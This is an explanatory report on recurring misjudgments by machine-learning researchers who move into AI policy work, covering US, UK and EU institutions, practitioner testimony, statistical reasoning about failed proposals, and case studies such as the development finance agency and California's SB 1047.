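# Recurring misjudgments by technical researchers who move into AI policy work

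## What changes when a researcher moves into policy work?

AI policy covers the laws, budgets, standards and company rules that govern how people build and use artificial intelligence. Miles Brundage (2024), who managed a policy team at OpenAI when he wrote a guide to careers in the field, describes it roughly as "authoritative decision-making about AI by public and private actors". Much of this work requires technical understanding, and researchers trained in machine learning, computer science or a related field have been moving into it. Colleagues judged their earlier work mainly on whether it was correct and new. Practitioners and career advisers report that these newcomers keep making the same few mistakes, which are hard to understand without some idea of who makes policy decisions and how that work differs from research.

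### Who makes AI policy

In the United States, only Congress can pass national laws, and it also sets the federal budget. Its 535 members deal with nearly every subject, so they rely on staffers, employees who read, filter and draft on a legislator's behalf. Some staffers work in the personal office of one senator or representative and cover many topics. Others work for a committee, a group of legislators who consider and rewrite bills in one area and decide which ones advance. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, ranks committee jobs above personal-office jobs for influence because every bill has to pass through a committee. Congress has little AI expertise, and Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes it as relying on briefings from industry and on fellows, outside experts who join an office for a limited time.

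The president's offices have about 2,000 staff. They set priorities for the rest of the executive branch and can act within hours by executive order, though an order cannot override a law. In October 2026 Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the White House's AI portfolio. He leads a task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Departments and agencies turn laws and orders into working rules. For instance, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls which advanced chips American firms may sell abroad. Most agency employees are civil servants who stay when the presidency changes hands, while the people at the top are political appointees who usually leave with the president.

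States legislate too, and often faster. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. By the time of Transformer's count, legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026. In Britain, civil servants prepare decisions and ministers make them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts EU laws, which the European Parliament and the national governments amend and adopt. The Commission also supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. In this report, "officials" means people who make or prepare public decisions, including legislators and their staff, ministers and civil servants.

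A few governments also employ researchers to test AI systems directly. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and part of its job is to tell policymakers what new models can do. Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British one, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). No law requires companies to let it test anything. It depends on their goodwill, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026), and an executive order of June 2026 only asks them to hand over new models 30 days before release.

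Outside government, think tanks develop proposals and try to get officials to use them. Advocacy groups do some of this too, but spend more of their effort on lobbying. Neither can make rules, so their influence depends on whether officials trust them. Company policy teams deal with governments and help write the company's own rules, which gives them some direct power over its products. Brundage's team at OpenAI included political scientists, lawyers, economists and philosophers as well as computer scientists.

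### How technical people get in

Fellowships are a common way into policy work in Washington, partly because ordinary federal hiring is slow and opaque and a fellowship can bypass much of it. Kiri Wagstaff (2026) describes a fairly typical path in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*. She spent nearly two decades at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, much of it on machine learning for space exploration, and then advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024. Some fellows go back to research. Serena Booth, in *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate*, describes working for the Democratic side of the Senate banking committee through a fellowship of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, before starting a laboratory at Brown University whose research agenda draws on what she learned in the Senate. The executive branch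 also takes fellows. *Lav Varshney Connects AI Research, Executive Policy, and Public Service*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how Varshney, an AI professor at the University of Illinois, spent 2022 to 2023 at the National Security Council.

A secondment works similarly, except that the researcher's employer lends them to a government office and takes them back at the end. Jobs at the testing institutes are closer to ordinary research jobs. In one advertisement, the AI Security Institute sought research scientists who would choose the questions, design the experiments and take responsibility for the conclusions, and it named a strong publication record as the usual evidence that they could. A researcher who takes such a job may notice little change until a finding has to go to a minister.

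Think tanks are the other usual choice, and they hire for a skill that research careers seldom reward. In *A New Role for Policy Analysts* (Issues in Science and Technology, early 2023), the director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued that academics struggle to justify the time policy work takes because universities give them little credit for it. The director wanted more specialist analysts to translate between academics and policymakers, but admitted that such people were few and their long-term career prospects uncertain.

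### How the work differs

A paper succeeds if it is correct and adds to what is known. According to Brundage, government and industry employ people to help the organisation make better decisions, and adding to public knowledge may or may not be part of that. Todd Moss, a former deputy assistant secretary of state, now runs the Energy for Growth Hub, a think tank on energy poverty. He puts the point more bluntly in *How to shape policy from outside government*, an interview by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which helps technology experts enter public service. Asked about people who cite a 75-page report as their impact, he replied that what matters is who uses the report, and for what.

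By that standard, failure is normal. Moss likens the work to venture capital, where most bets lose. Andrew Selee, a former think tank executive quoted by 80,000 Hours, thought that most think tanks "would probably fail most of the time" if they were judged on getting policy implemented. A researcher can send a rejected paper to another journal next month, but a proposal that is left out of a bill may not get another chance for years. New ideas also count for less than a researcher would expect. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* says that good ideas are often less of a bottleneck than the details of implementation, the politics between agencies and drafting language that holds up. Moss describes the aim as making "the best of a complete mess", and doubts that the world's leading expert on a subject would call the result a success.

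Researchers who move into policy work usually get less public credit. Research papers list their authors in a meaningful order, but many policy documents name no authors, and others carry the name of a policymaker who drew on the work of unnamed staff. A person's contribution may be one part of a much longer document, and outsiders can't identify it. Brundage advises people to "optimize for experience and impact, not credit", while keeping a private record of everything they have contributed to. He thinks the loss is smaller than it looks, since employers in the field understand how policy documents are credited and candidates can describe their unsigned work when they apply.

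Researchers also lose some autonomy. Brundage warns that people in government or a company have less say over what they work on and more trouble publishing, because readers may mistake a personal paper for the organisation's official position. He groups academia with think tanks and other civil society organisations as places where people can still choose their questions and be seen as relatively impartial. Moss's think tank fits that description poorly, because most of its influential work consists of unpublished memos of one or two pages, each written for a single official. How much freedom a researcher gives up therefore depends on the employer as well as the sector.

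The timing and pace of work also change. Brundage thinks many AI policy papers fail on timing alone, because some come too early and are too abstract to act on, while others are specific enough but arrive after the decision. Even a month's delay can keep a paper from helping. In Stanford FSI's *Technology, National Security, and Public Policy*, a Stanford fellow who spent a summer with Senator John Hickenlooper's staff recalls giving the senator three-minute briefings and having to turn sprawling technical papers into recommendations that named an authority, a standard, a budget or a deadline. Weeks of more than 60 hours are common when Congress is in session. In *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*, Anna Nickelson, a roboticist who worked for a senator, describes the recess as almost eerily quiet and as the time when staff get back to legislation and long projects. White House staff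 have a less predictable schedule. Dean Ball, a former adviser there, wrote that "the pace and character of your workday can change at a moment's notice."

Busy officials rarely read papers. At the Center for Global Development, the think tank where Moss worked before joining the State Department, the standard product was the cross-country growth regression, a statistical comparison of many countries that tries to isolate what makes economies grow. In government, Moss never saw a regression table. Moss instead received a steady stream of summaries, usually a page or less, that covered only what the reader needed to know, how credible it was and how to use it to make a decision. After returning to think tank work, Moss stopped running these regressions, having concluded that plenty of good analysis was already going unread because nobody had translated it for policymakers. Officials also have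 only a few pressing questions at any time, and Moss thinks work that answers any other question is irrelevant to them, however short it is.

This is one person's memory of a job in African affairs, and AI offices may differ. The accounts from the Senate support it, though, as does a recent British example, the four-page letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in November. Moss also allows for exceptions. Someone who wants to adjust the rules on nuclear safety may need a very detailed report, because the people who write those rules have to work through the detail. The same is presumably true of the engineers at a testing institute.

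Giving up ownership of the result may be the hardest change to accept. Moss wants officials to own the policies that come out of the Hub's work, and says the Hub would undermine the effort by claiming them in public. One example of handing over an idea is the plan for what became the US Development Finance Corporation, an agency that invests in poorer countries. When Moss and a colleague, Ben Leo, first pitched it to Bob Corker, the Republican who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Corker stood up and called it a terrible idea. They came back with answers, and by the third conversation Corker's staffer was bringing them improvements and the proposal had changed a good deal.

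Inside government, the employer also decides whether anyone else sees the work, so a scientist cannot simply post a result. The American testing centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently brought the centre's staff under its informal supervision. Critics fear that the findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others expect the centre to gain standing and perhaps money.

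### What counts as a misjudgment

In this report, a misjudgment is a choice that was poor given what the person wanted and what they could have known at the time, even if it happened to succeed. Plenty goes wrong in policy work without anyone making an error, so a sound attempt that fails does not count.

Collin Burns's brief appointment shows why the distinction matters. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. He was out after four days. The Next Web attributes this to his ties to Anthropic, and MeriTalk, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that the White House had only just realised he once worked there. The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The appointment went very badly,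 but it is hard to find a poor choice by Burns in these accounts. His employment history was presumably no secret when the department offered him the job.

Whether a decision was a misjudgment depends just as much on the researcher's aim. Suppose a researcher publishes a draft law that has no chance of passing. This was probably a misjudgment if the goal was to change the law that year, but it may have been sensible if the goal was to get people arguing about the idea, since a proposal that nobody adopts can still lead policymakers to take the idea more seriously. Outsiders usually see only the result, so a story about a failed proposal is weak evidence of a mistake unless the teller also knows what the researcher wanted to achieve and what they could have found out beforehand.

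Practitioners report five errors in particular, mostly from memory:

1. Researchers propose what is technically best even when it cannot pass. One asks Congress for a new agency to license every large training run, in a year when the majority party has promised to create no new regulators.
2. They underrate procedure and relationships. A well-drafted amendment reaches a committee staffer a week after the committee finished with the bill, from a sender the staffer has never heard of.
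3. They expect argument alone to persuade officials. A representative is worried about jobs in the district, and the researcher responds with a fourth chart of benchmark scores.
4. They claim more certainty than they have. A minister hears that a dangerous capability will arrive within 18 months, with no range around the date and no mention of the colleagues who disagree.
5. They bring a researcher's openness into confidential settings. A staffer shares a draft bill in private, and that evening the researcher posts a careful analysis of it so that others can check the reasoning.

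## Who reports these errors, and are they peculiar to AI researchers?

Most of the people who describe these five errors are career advisers, former officials, or researchers who moved into policy themselves. None of them seems to have counted how often the errors happen. Scientists in other fields have been getting similar advice for about half a century, and two British academics have reviewed it systematically.

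### The advice that other academics get

In *The dos and don'ts of influencing policy*, Oliver and Cairney (2019) collected published tips on how researchers and policymakers can work together better. In the summer of 2018 they searched three academic databases (Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar), along with several policy journals and websites. They kept 86 publications after excluding news reports, book reviews, general commentary and empirical studies that offered no tips. The oldest dated from 1971, and 34 had appeared in the previous two years. Most were blog posts, letters and editorials, often in journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*, and many of the writers had moved between universities and government.

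Oliver and Cairney condensed the advice into eight recommendations:

1. Do high-quality research.
2. Make it relevant and readable.
3. Understand how policy is made.
4. Be accessible to policymakers, and engage with them routinely, flexibly and humbly.
5. Decide whether to be an issue advocate, who argues for a particular option, or an honest broker, who sets out the options without pressing for one.
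6. Build relationships with policymakers, and agree on ground rules.
7. Be entrepreneurial, or find someone who is.
8. Keep asking whether to engage at all, and whether it is working.

All five errors from the AI list appear here as advice. For instance, writers warn under the third recommendation that research seldom becomes a policy proposal unchanged and that researchers need to learn whom to influence and when. Others tell researchers to be open about uncertainty, and some of the suggested ground rules cover confidentiality.

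The advice hardly varies between decades, or between fields as different as gerontology, ecology and economics. But Oliver and Cairney found that the 86 publications often cite each other, sometimes repeating the exact phrasing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the writers had reached the same advice independently. They also found that the publications mostly assume their tips work without showing it.

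A search for tips would be expected to turn up opinion, but more academic studies have a similar weakness. In *How should academics engage in policymaking to achieve impact?*, Cairney and Oliver discuss an earlier review of 145 articles on what stops policymakers from using evidence. Most of the articles were about health and gave the researchers' side of the story. When Cairney looked at environmental science, he found the same reliance on personal experience and on surveys of scientists about the obstacles they had met.

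The organisations that run training and exchanges have not filled the gap either. In *What works to promote research-policy engagement?*, Oliver, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) identified 1,923 activities at 513 organisations, including courses, secondments and networking events, and found published evaluations for about 6% of them. Only nine of the 253 activities meant to build researchers' skills, the category closest to the advice discussed here, had an evaluation.

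The advice also contradicts itself. Oliver and Cairney name eight matters on which it conflicts, and their review contains examples on each side:

| Question | Some writers advise | Others advise or observe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as good evidence? | Rigorous trials and systematic reviews | Policymakers often prefer the candid opinion of someone they trust |
| How should one communicate it? | Convey the complexity and the uncertainty | Make simple, definitive statements, or tell an emotional story |
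| What is engagement for? | Getting research used | Listening and learning, with no other aim |
| Who defines the problem? | Researchers and officials together, from the start | Officials, so fit the evidence to the story they already believe |
| How far should one go? | Recommend a policy and fight for it | Present the evidence and leave the politics to specialist advisers |
| Ground rules or trust? | Agree in advance on confidentiality, data and ownership | Build a real rapport and become a "professional friend" |
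| What does "entrepreneurial" mean? | Become a persuasive, media-savvy figure | Hire a broker to do the persuading |
| Is engagement a choice? | No, it is a duty for academics on public salaries | Yes, and only the truly motivated should do it |

These conflicts make the advice hard to test, because after almost any failure an adviser can find a tip that the researcher ignored. A researcher who fails to influence a minister can be faulted for not being definitive if they gave a wide range of dates, or for not conveying uncertainty if they gave a single date.

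Cairney and Oliver later complained, in a post for UPEN, a network of universities that work with policymakers, that readers had mostly shared the eight tips and skipped the criticism. "We have become part of the problem that we sought to reduce," they wrote. They reprinted the tips with a warning beside each one. In the warning about readability, they say a one-page summary may well have no effect, because people in politics fit evidence to what their audience already believes. This is in tension with Todd Moss's praise for the one-page memo, although Moss writes each memo for a particular official and so presumably does some of that fitting.

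### Who is speaking about AI policy

Accounts of these errors in AI policy come from a small group of people, most of whom have something at stake. Miles Brundage is among those better placed to describe them. When he wrote his guide, he was giving career advice several times a week and had worked in a university, the Department of Energy and a company. He also worked for OpenAI, which would be subject to AI rules, and he warns that his jobs have probably biased him. His guide is mainly about policy research, so it is less useful on what goes wrong in a legislator's office.

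80,000 Hours and the Horizon Institute for Public Service meet many newcomers, and Horizon says it draws on conversations with hundreds of hiring managers, policy leaders and job seekers. But organisations that offer guidance or fellowships have a reason to describe the errors as common and fixable. Moss, whom Horizon interviewed, has worked both inside and outside government and speaks openly about his own mistakes. However, his field is energy and development, and the quiet, personal style he recommends is also the one his think tank uses.

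Former officials can describe how researchers come across to people in government. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, Dean Ball, the organising author of the Trump administration's 2025 AI strategy, explains how he gained influence in a White House office with no formal power. He had asked former staff of that office, going back to Bill Clinton's second term, what had worked for them. By his account, titles below the top rank mattered little compared with being someone colleagues wanted in the room, and visiting agencies in person helped enormously. This supports the claim that newcomers underrate relationships, but it is one man's explanation of his own success, given soon after he left an administration that he warmly defended.

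The closest thing to a study comes from MATS Research, an organisation that trains AI safety researchers. In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from across the field. They reported that many technically strong candidates for governance jobs did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how policy gets made. They also said the candidates who did well could accept partial wins and build relationships with people who disagreed with them. These reports closely match the first two errors on the list. Only a few of the interviews dealt with governance, however, and Teichman describes the result as a synthesis of impressions. The interviewees were also judging applicants, who may learn a good deal in their first months on the job.

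This testimony has begun to circulate in the way Oliver and Cairney describe. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts on hiring, draws on five earlier posts to list the skills that governance roles require. The list includes knowing what agencies exist, a feel for political timing and the ability to accept partial wins, all in words very close to Teichman's. The author praises Teichman's post elsewhere in the review. Treating the two as independent would probably mean counting the same few interviews twice. The author acknowledges that public information on governance hiring is scarce and that this is the review's least certain section.

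No survey or interview study from 2025 or 2026 has come to light that asks technical people in AI policy about their own misjudgments. One might exist, but none of the sources here mentions it. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) reports what 38 leaders of AI safety organisations want in a hire. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* shows that employers expect a policy lead to have worked directly with government. This suggests that they think the experience matters, but the survey doesn't cover what goes wrong without it. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* draws on interviews with current and former technologists from eight agencies, but covers how agencies use AI.

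People who tried and failed are largely missing from this literature. Oliver and Cairney note that most of the advice they read came from people who considered themselves successful, and think it will mainly help others who are already confident and well connected. Martin (2025) adds that the "stars" who feature in this literature are unusual and often owe their access to a privileged social position. A junior researcher who copies their habits will not get the same meetings. When people whose move failed do write about it, their account may end before the policy work begins. Someone who retrains, applies for every technology policy job in the country and never gets an interview has learned something about the job market, but has had no chance to make mistakes with policymakers.

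It still seems safe to believe that all five errors happen, because hiring managers and officials have no obvious reason to invent candidates who confuse a committee with an agency. But this kind of testimony can't show how often the errors happen or how much a researcher gains by avoiding them.

### What a failure can tell us

It is hard to tell from failed proposals what researchers did wrong, because most attempts to influence policy fail anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *Tech policy is only frustrating 90% of the time*, write that their contacts with policymakers usually have "no discernible impact". Both are computer scientists at Princeton with considerable policy experience, including testimony to the New Jersey legislature. They continue because the occasional success does much more than their academic work could.

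The 90% in Narayanan and Kapoor's title is a figure of speech, and nobody seems to have measured the real rate. They say measuring it would be hard because policy documents rarely include the source of an idea and the effect may take years to appear. Some of their apparent failures may have worked without their knowledge. But Moss also calls the failure rate "huge", and Cairney and Oliver write in the UPEN post that most policy entrepreneurs fail and that success depends more on the political environment than on individual skill. Nine in ten is a reasonable working assumption.

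Suppose researchers make 100 proposals, and 30 of them rest on a misjudgment so serious that they are bound to fail. The other 70 are sound, but 63 of them (90%) fail too. Of the 93 failures, 30 (32%) involved a misjudgment. Learning that a proposal failed should therefore raise an observer's estimate of the chance that it rested on a misjudgment from 30% to 32%.

A failure would be much stronger evidence of a misjudgment in a field where good work usually succeeds. If only one in ten of the sound proposals failed, there would be 37 failures, and 81% of them would involve a misjudgment. An engineer is right to look for a mistake when a bridge falls down, because well-designed bridges almost never do. Researchers who bring that habit to policy will find mistakes where there were none, and so will the advisers who comment on their work.

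A long run of failures is only somewhat better evidence of misjudgment. A researcher who makes only sound proposals, each with a one in ten chance of success, still has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. If 30% of researchers misjudge every proposal and always fail, and the rest are like this one, then ten straight failures raise the probability that a given researcher is in the first group from 30% to 55%. These figures assume the ten attempts are independent. In practice, one hostile committee chair could block all ten, and the failures would then be even weaker evidence about the researcher.

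In the example, every success came from a sound proposal, so a success is evidence of good judgment, but it doesn't show which part of the approach helped. A former official may remember visiting agencies, writing short memos and staying out of the newspapers. To know whether any of these made a difference, the official would have to know how many people did the same and failed, and people who failed are seldom asked to write guides.

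Real misjudgments are probably less drastic than the ones in the example, which makes them even harder to detect. If an error halved the chance of success from 10% to 5%, the loss would be serious, but over 20 proposals it would mean one success instead of two, which nobody could notice from their own career. By the usual statistical formula, a study would need more than 400 proposals with the error and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and no adviser has records of that many.

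Asking how an attempt went is often more useful than asking whether it succeeded. A committee staffer can correctly say that an amendment arrived a week too late, even if it would have failed had it arrived on time. This observation doesn't show how much the delay mattered, but it identifies a poor choice without relying on the outcome. Advice based on such observations deserves more trust than advice inferred from wins and losses.

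### Whether AI is a special case

Scientists from other fields describe much the same experience. In Issues in Science and Technology's *“R&D” Means Something Different on Capitol Hill*, a fisheries biologist recalls joining a Senate office as its "science person" and covering subjects from clean energy to toxic waste sites. Neither a master's degree in public policy nor insiders' published accounts had adequately prepared the biologist, who had to learn to put speed first and to rethink what makes someone an expert. SCI (2020), a programme at Harvard Medical School, studied scientists who had moved into science policy and found that they often stressed humility and respect, but struggled to generalise about the difficulties because their backgrounds and jobs were so varied. This is a reason to be careful with any short list of errors, including this report's.

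Career policy analysts may make most of these errors too. Shaikh (2025), in *Career Advice for Policy Researchers*, draws on eight years in think tanks, most recently as a defence analyst at RAND, and writes for people whose whole career is in policy. He warns them about producing work that decision-makers can't use, delivering reports after the decision, writing "in a bubble" without learning about the political constraints, and placing too much confidence in their own forecasts. Like the others, he offers experience and no data. If he is right, distance from decision-makers may matter more than a background in machine learning. He doesn't mention the fifth error, excessive openness, which could be more particular to researchers.

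Narayanan and Kapoor argue that technology policy is no harder than other fields that need deep expertise, such as health or nuclear policy. Legislators don't have to be experts, because they can rely on staffers and agencies with technical knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that policy need not keep pace with the technology, because policy deals with the technology's effects on people, and existing laws against fraud and discrimination already cover many of AI's harms.

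This seems right about the errors themselves, but AI researchers may meet less resistance when they make them. Ball told Statecraft that many officials have no settled ways of thinking about AI. An ecologist at a ministry will usually find people with firm views on farming and fishing, who can quickly point out what is wrong with a proposal. An AI researcher may find people who are waiting for someone to explain the subject. That makes it easier for the researcher to get good advice accepted, but it also removes a check on mistakes.

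*The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (Mittelsteadt, 2023) gives the example of a task force that Congress set up to plan a national computing resource for AI researchers. Congress required the task force's 12 leaders to be technical experts. Their 104-page report explained in detail how to run the resource, but devoted two paragraphs to the problem the resource was meant to solve, which was that the cost of computing might shut out smaller players. Mittelsteadt, himself a computer scientist, considers this a question for economists and thinks the task force assumed an obstacle that market research mostly does not find.

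He wrote this for the Mercatus Center, a think tank that generally favours markets over regulation, and a reader can doubt his view of computing costs but accept his point about who was asked. The case also dates from the first rush of official interest in AI, and officials may defer less now. The mistake he describes differs slightly from the five, because the experts did competent work on the part they understood, and nobody with the standing to object asked whether it was the right part. Ecologists, by contrast, are more likely to complain of being ignored.

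Another difference favours the researchers. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the available technical tools, and found significant gaps between what governments wanted to do and what anyone knew how to do. Suppose a draft law requires companies to certify that a model has no hidden dangerous abilities. Testers can find an ability, but they can't prove that none remains. A researcher who says so may sound like the newcomer who puts technical purity ahead of politics, but the objection is sound. A staffer who mistakes it for inexperience could end up with a law nobody can carry out.

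## Why do technically ideal proposals fail, and should one ask for less?

A researcher can be right that a draft law is unworkable and then suggest a replacement that no legislature would pass. The habit behind this mistake works well in research.

### How the error arises

A researcher who wants to reduce the chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe might start by listing measures that might help, such as published safety plans, incident reports, outside audits and a licence for every large training run. The researcher then estimates how much each would reduce the risk and recommends the combination that reduces it most. Whether a legislature will accept that combination can seem like a separate question for politicians.

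A proposal's chance of passing depends on what it contains. A licensing requirement gives a company's lawyers much more to fight than a duty to publish a plan does, so adding one to a bill lowers the chance that anything passes. Researchers who ignore this are treating politics like noise in a machine-learning experiment. Machine-learning teams often choose a measure of success, try several methods and report the one with the best score. They can average out chance differences between runs because those differences don't favour any particular method. If politics worked the same way and every proposal had the same 10% chance of passing, the best proposal on paper would also be the best one to put forward.

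The researcher has estimated how far licensing would reduce the risk, but has left out who would pay for it, who must comply and who can block it. A licensing agency needs inspectors, whose salaries have to come out of somebody's budget. Companies need to know what they must do to get a licence. Most legislatures also have several veto points, where one person or body can stop a proposal, so one committee chair who dislikes new agencies may be enough to kill it.

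A judge of an AI policy contest reports that the most common fault in the entries was forgetting the people who would have to follow the rules. Entrants hadn't asked whether an organisation could understand a rule, comply with it, or show that it had complied. They also overlooked that the same rule can burden some organisations much more than others. The judge thought that people who go straight from university into academic jobs often have little idea how much practice differs from what is on paper, and mentioned that one of the best policy researchers they knew had once worked in a warehouse. This is an informal comment about one contest, but the judge could see the fault in the entries without knowing how they would have fared in a legislature.

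The classic account of why policymakers don't work like this researcher is by the political scientist Charles Lindblom. *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959) describes two ways an administrator might decide what to do about inflation. Under the comprehensive method, the administrator lists every relevant value, including full employment, business profits and the safety of small savings, and works out how much of one is worth giving up for more of another. The administrator then lists all the possible policies, from strict central control to leaving everything to the market, and uses economic theory to find the one that scores highest. Under the limited method, the administrator aims to keep prices level, bears one or two other goals in mind and disregards the rest.

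Lindblom thought the comprehensive method was impossible for complicated problems because nobody has enough information and people disagree about values. People also often find out what they want only by comparing real options. In his table of the two methods, which the University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?* reproduces, he therefore treats choosing goals and analysing policies as one task. The usual test of a good policy is then whether people who want different things can agree on it. Two legislators may both support incident reports, one to protect consumers and the other to keep watch on foreign hackers, without having to agree on the reason.

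This also helps explain why officials and outside experts frustrate each other. Travelwest's *Incrementalism (or muddling through)* gives Lindblom's example of urban traffic control, where an official knows each step that led to the present policy and an outsider doesn't. Each may talk intelligently and still leave the other dissatisfied. An AI researcher who proposes compulsory audits may not know that the committee considering the proposal dropped an audit rule two years earlier, or why.

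Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, judges that Lindblom's argument about conflict in policymaking has grown stronger, but that hardly anyone now uses muddling through as a complete strategy. Its elements are common in many applied fields, often alongside the comprehensive method's optimising. So a researcher can keep optimising, but has to count the chance of adoption as part of a proposal's value.

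### When a smaller proposal is worth more

Suppose an ideal law would be worth 100 points and has a 2% chance of passing, while a partial law would be worth 30 points and has a 25% chance. Multiplying value by probability gives an expected value of 2 for the ideal law and 7.5 for the partial one, so the partial law is the better bet by a factor of almost four.

These inputs are guesses, and changing them can change the answer. If the ideal law had an 8% chance of passing, it would be slightly the better bet, and few people can tell a 2% chance from an 8% one. Todd Moss told the Horizon Institute for Public Service that people inside government are in a much better position to judge what is feasible, so asking them is probably the easiest way to improve the estimate.

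Cutting two thirds of a law may leave a third of its value or almost none. For instance, a bill might keep the duty to publish a safety plan but lose the only clause that lets anyone check whether the company follows it. Technical researchers have an advantage here, because a staffer may not be able to tell which clauses the rest of the bill depends on.

Legislatures return to the same subjects, but the example also treats each proposal as a single attempt. Suppose that, if nothing passes now, the ideal law has a 10% chance of passing later, perhaps because an accident changes people's minds. Asking for the ideal law now is then worth 11.8, with 2 from this attempt and 9.8 from the 98% of cases in which it fails now but may pass later.

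Asking for the partial law is worth 7.5 now. In the 75% of cases where it fails, the ideal law still has a 10% chance of passing later, which adds another 7.5. In the other 25%, the partial law is in force, and replacing it with the ideal law would add the remaining 70. The chance of that replacement depends on whether the partial law blocks the ideal law or makes it easier to pass. The table gives the totals for this case and for one in which the ideal law starts with a 40% chance of passing later.

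| What the researcher asks for now | Expected value if the ideal law's later chance is 10% | Expected value if it is 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ideal law | 11.8 | 41.2 |
| A partial law that blocks the ideal one for good | 15.0 | 37.5 |
| A partial law that leaves the later chance unchanged | 16.8 | 44.5 |
| A partial law that raises the later chance by 20 points | 20.3 | 48.0 |

If the ideal law has only a 10% chance of passing later, the partial law is the better choice even if it rules out the ideal one for good. Blocking the ideal law makes the partial law the worse choice only if the ideal law would otherwise have had more than about a 24% chance of passing later. People who reject a compromise because it would reduce pressure for the ideal law should therefore have some reason to think that the pressure would have succeeded.

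But a failed attempt at the ideal law can also improve its later chances by making the idea familiar. If the law starts with a 10% chance, the failed attempt would only have to raise that to just over 15% to make the ideal law a better request than a partial law that doesn't affect later chances. Nobody could measure a change that small, and reasonable people will disagree about whether it happens. The example also ignores delay, which favours the partial law if the harm might come before the ideal law passes.

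A partial law can block a stronger one. A weak national law may override stricter state laws. Legislators may feel they have dealt with the subject, and companies that have paid to comply with one set of rules will resist another. But a modest law can also lead to a stronger one, by creating an office whose staff understand the subject or by producing incident reports that show whether more is needed.

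### A plan that changed without shrinking

Moss and Ben Leo's plan for a US development finance agency might seem to show the value of asking for less. Senator Bob Corker at first called it a terrible idea. Moss tells the longer story in the Center for Global Development's *How Might Think Tanks Make Real Things Happen?* (2020). The new agency would replace the Overseas Private Investment Corporation (OPIC), a small agency that lent to private projects in poorer countries and insured them against political risk. Conservatives and left-wing members of Congress had jointly tried to abolish OPIC in 1997. In 2011, Moss and Leo used a napkin to sketch a wish list for a larger agency, and by 2015 they had turned it into a 35-page blueprint.

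The plan's proponents addressed the question of who pays from the start by designing the agency to bring in more money than it cost. Over the years they loosened some parts of the plan and abandoned others, including the idea of absorbing part of another trade agency. After Donald Trump's election in 2016, they put less emphasis on results in poor countries and more on American competitiveness. They also examined the main conservative objection, that OPIC gave handouts to big companies. Leo and an assistant, who were hardly neutral judges, collected data on nearly 1,500 projects over 15 years and concluded that the charge was wrong.

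The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Corker, Coons Introduce Bill to Modernize U.S. Approach to Development Finance* (2018) confirms that Corker introduced the bill with Chris Coons, a Democrat. It traces the concept to the president's budget request and mentions neither Moss nor Leo, which fits Moss's preference for letting policymakers treat the idea as their own. The account of the angry first meeting comes only from Moss.

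Congress did scale back some of the plan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *BUILD Act*, the Senate bill would have authorised the agency for two decades, but the final law allowed seven years. Moss and Leo had given way on details, emphasis and duration, but the new agency could still commit up to $60 billion, about twice as much as OPIC, and could buy shares in projects, which OPIC could not. This is good evidence for reworking a proposal with the people who object to it, but weaker evidence for starting with a modest one.

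It is also a success story told by one of the winners, who gives luck much of the credit. In early 2017 the plan seemed to have no chance of passing for at least four years, and Trump's first budget proposed closing OPIC. Then officials began looking for an answer to China's investments abroad, and the plan was ready. It became law in October 2018, though a 2% chance would have been a sensible estimate in the spring of 2017.

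### What happened in California and New York

State AI bills offer a more direct comparison, because California's governor vetoed a demanding one and signed a narrower one exactly a year later. The vetoed bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down completely before they began training it (Tech Policy Press, *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). It would also have made developers liable, in some form, for "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024).

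The bill seemed to have a chance of becoming law. The Senate had passed it 32 to 1, and Wiener had already amended it and was about to amend it again, according to the June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). The Assembly then passed it by roughly three to one, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose whom to regulate. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he wrote could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialised models turned out to be just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data. But he accepted that the state should act before a catastrophe, and that California might have to act alone.

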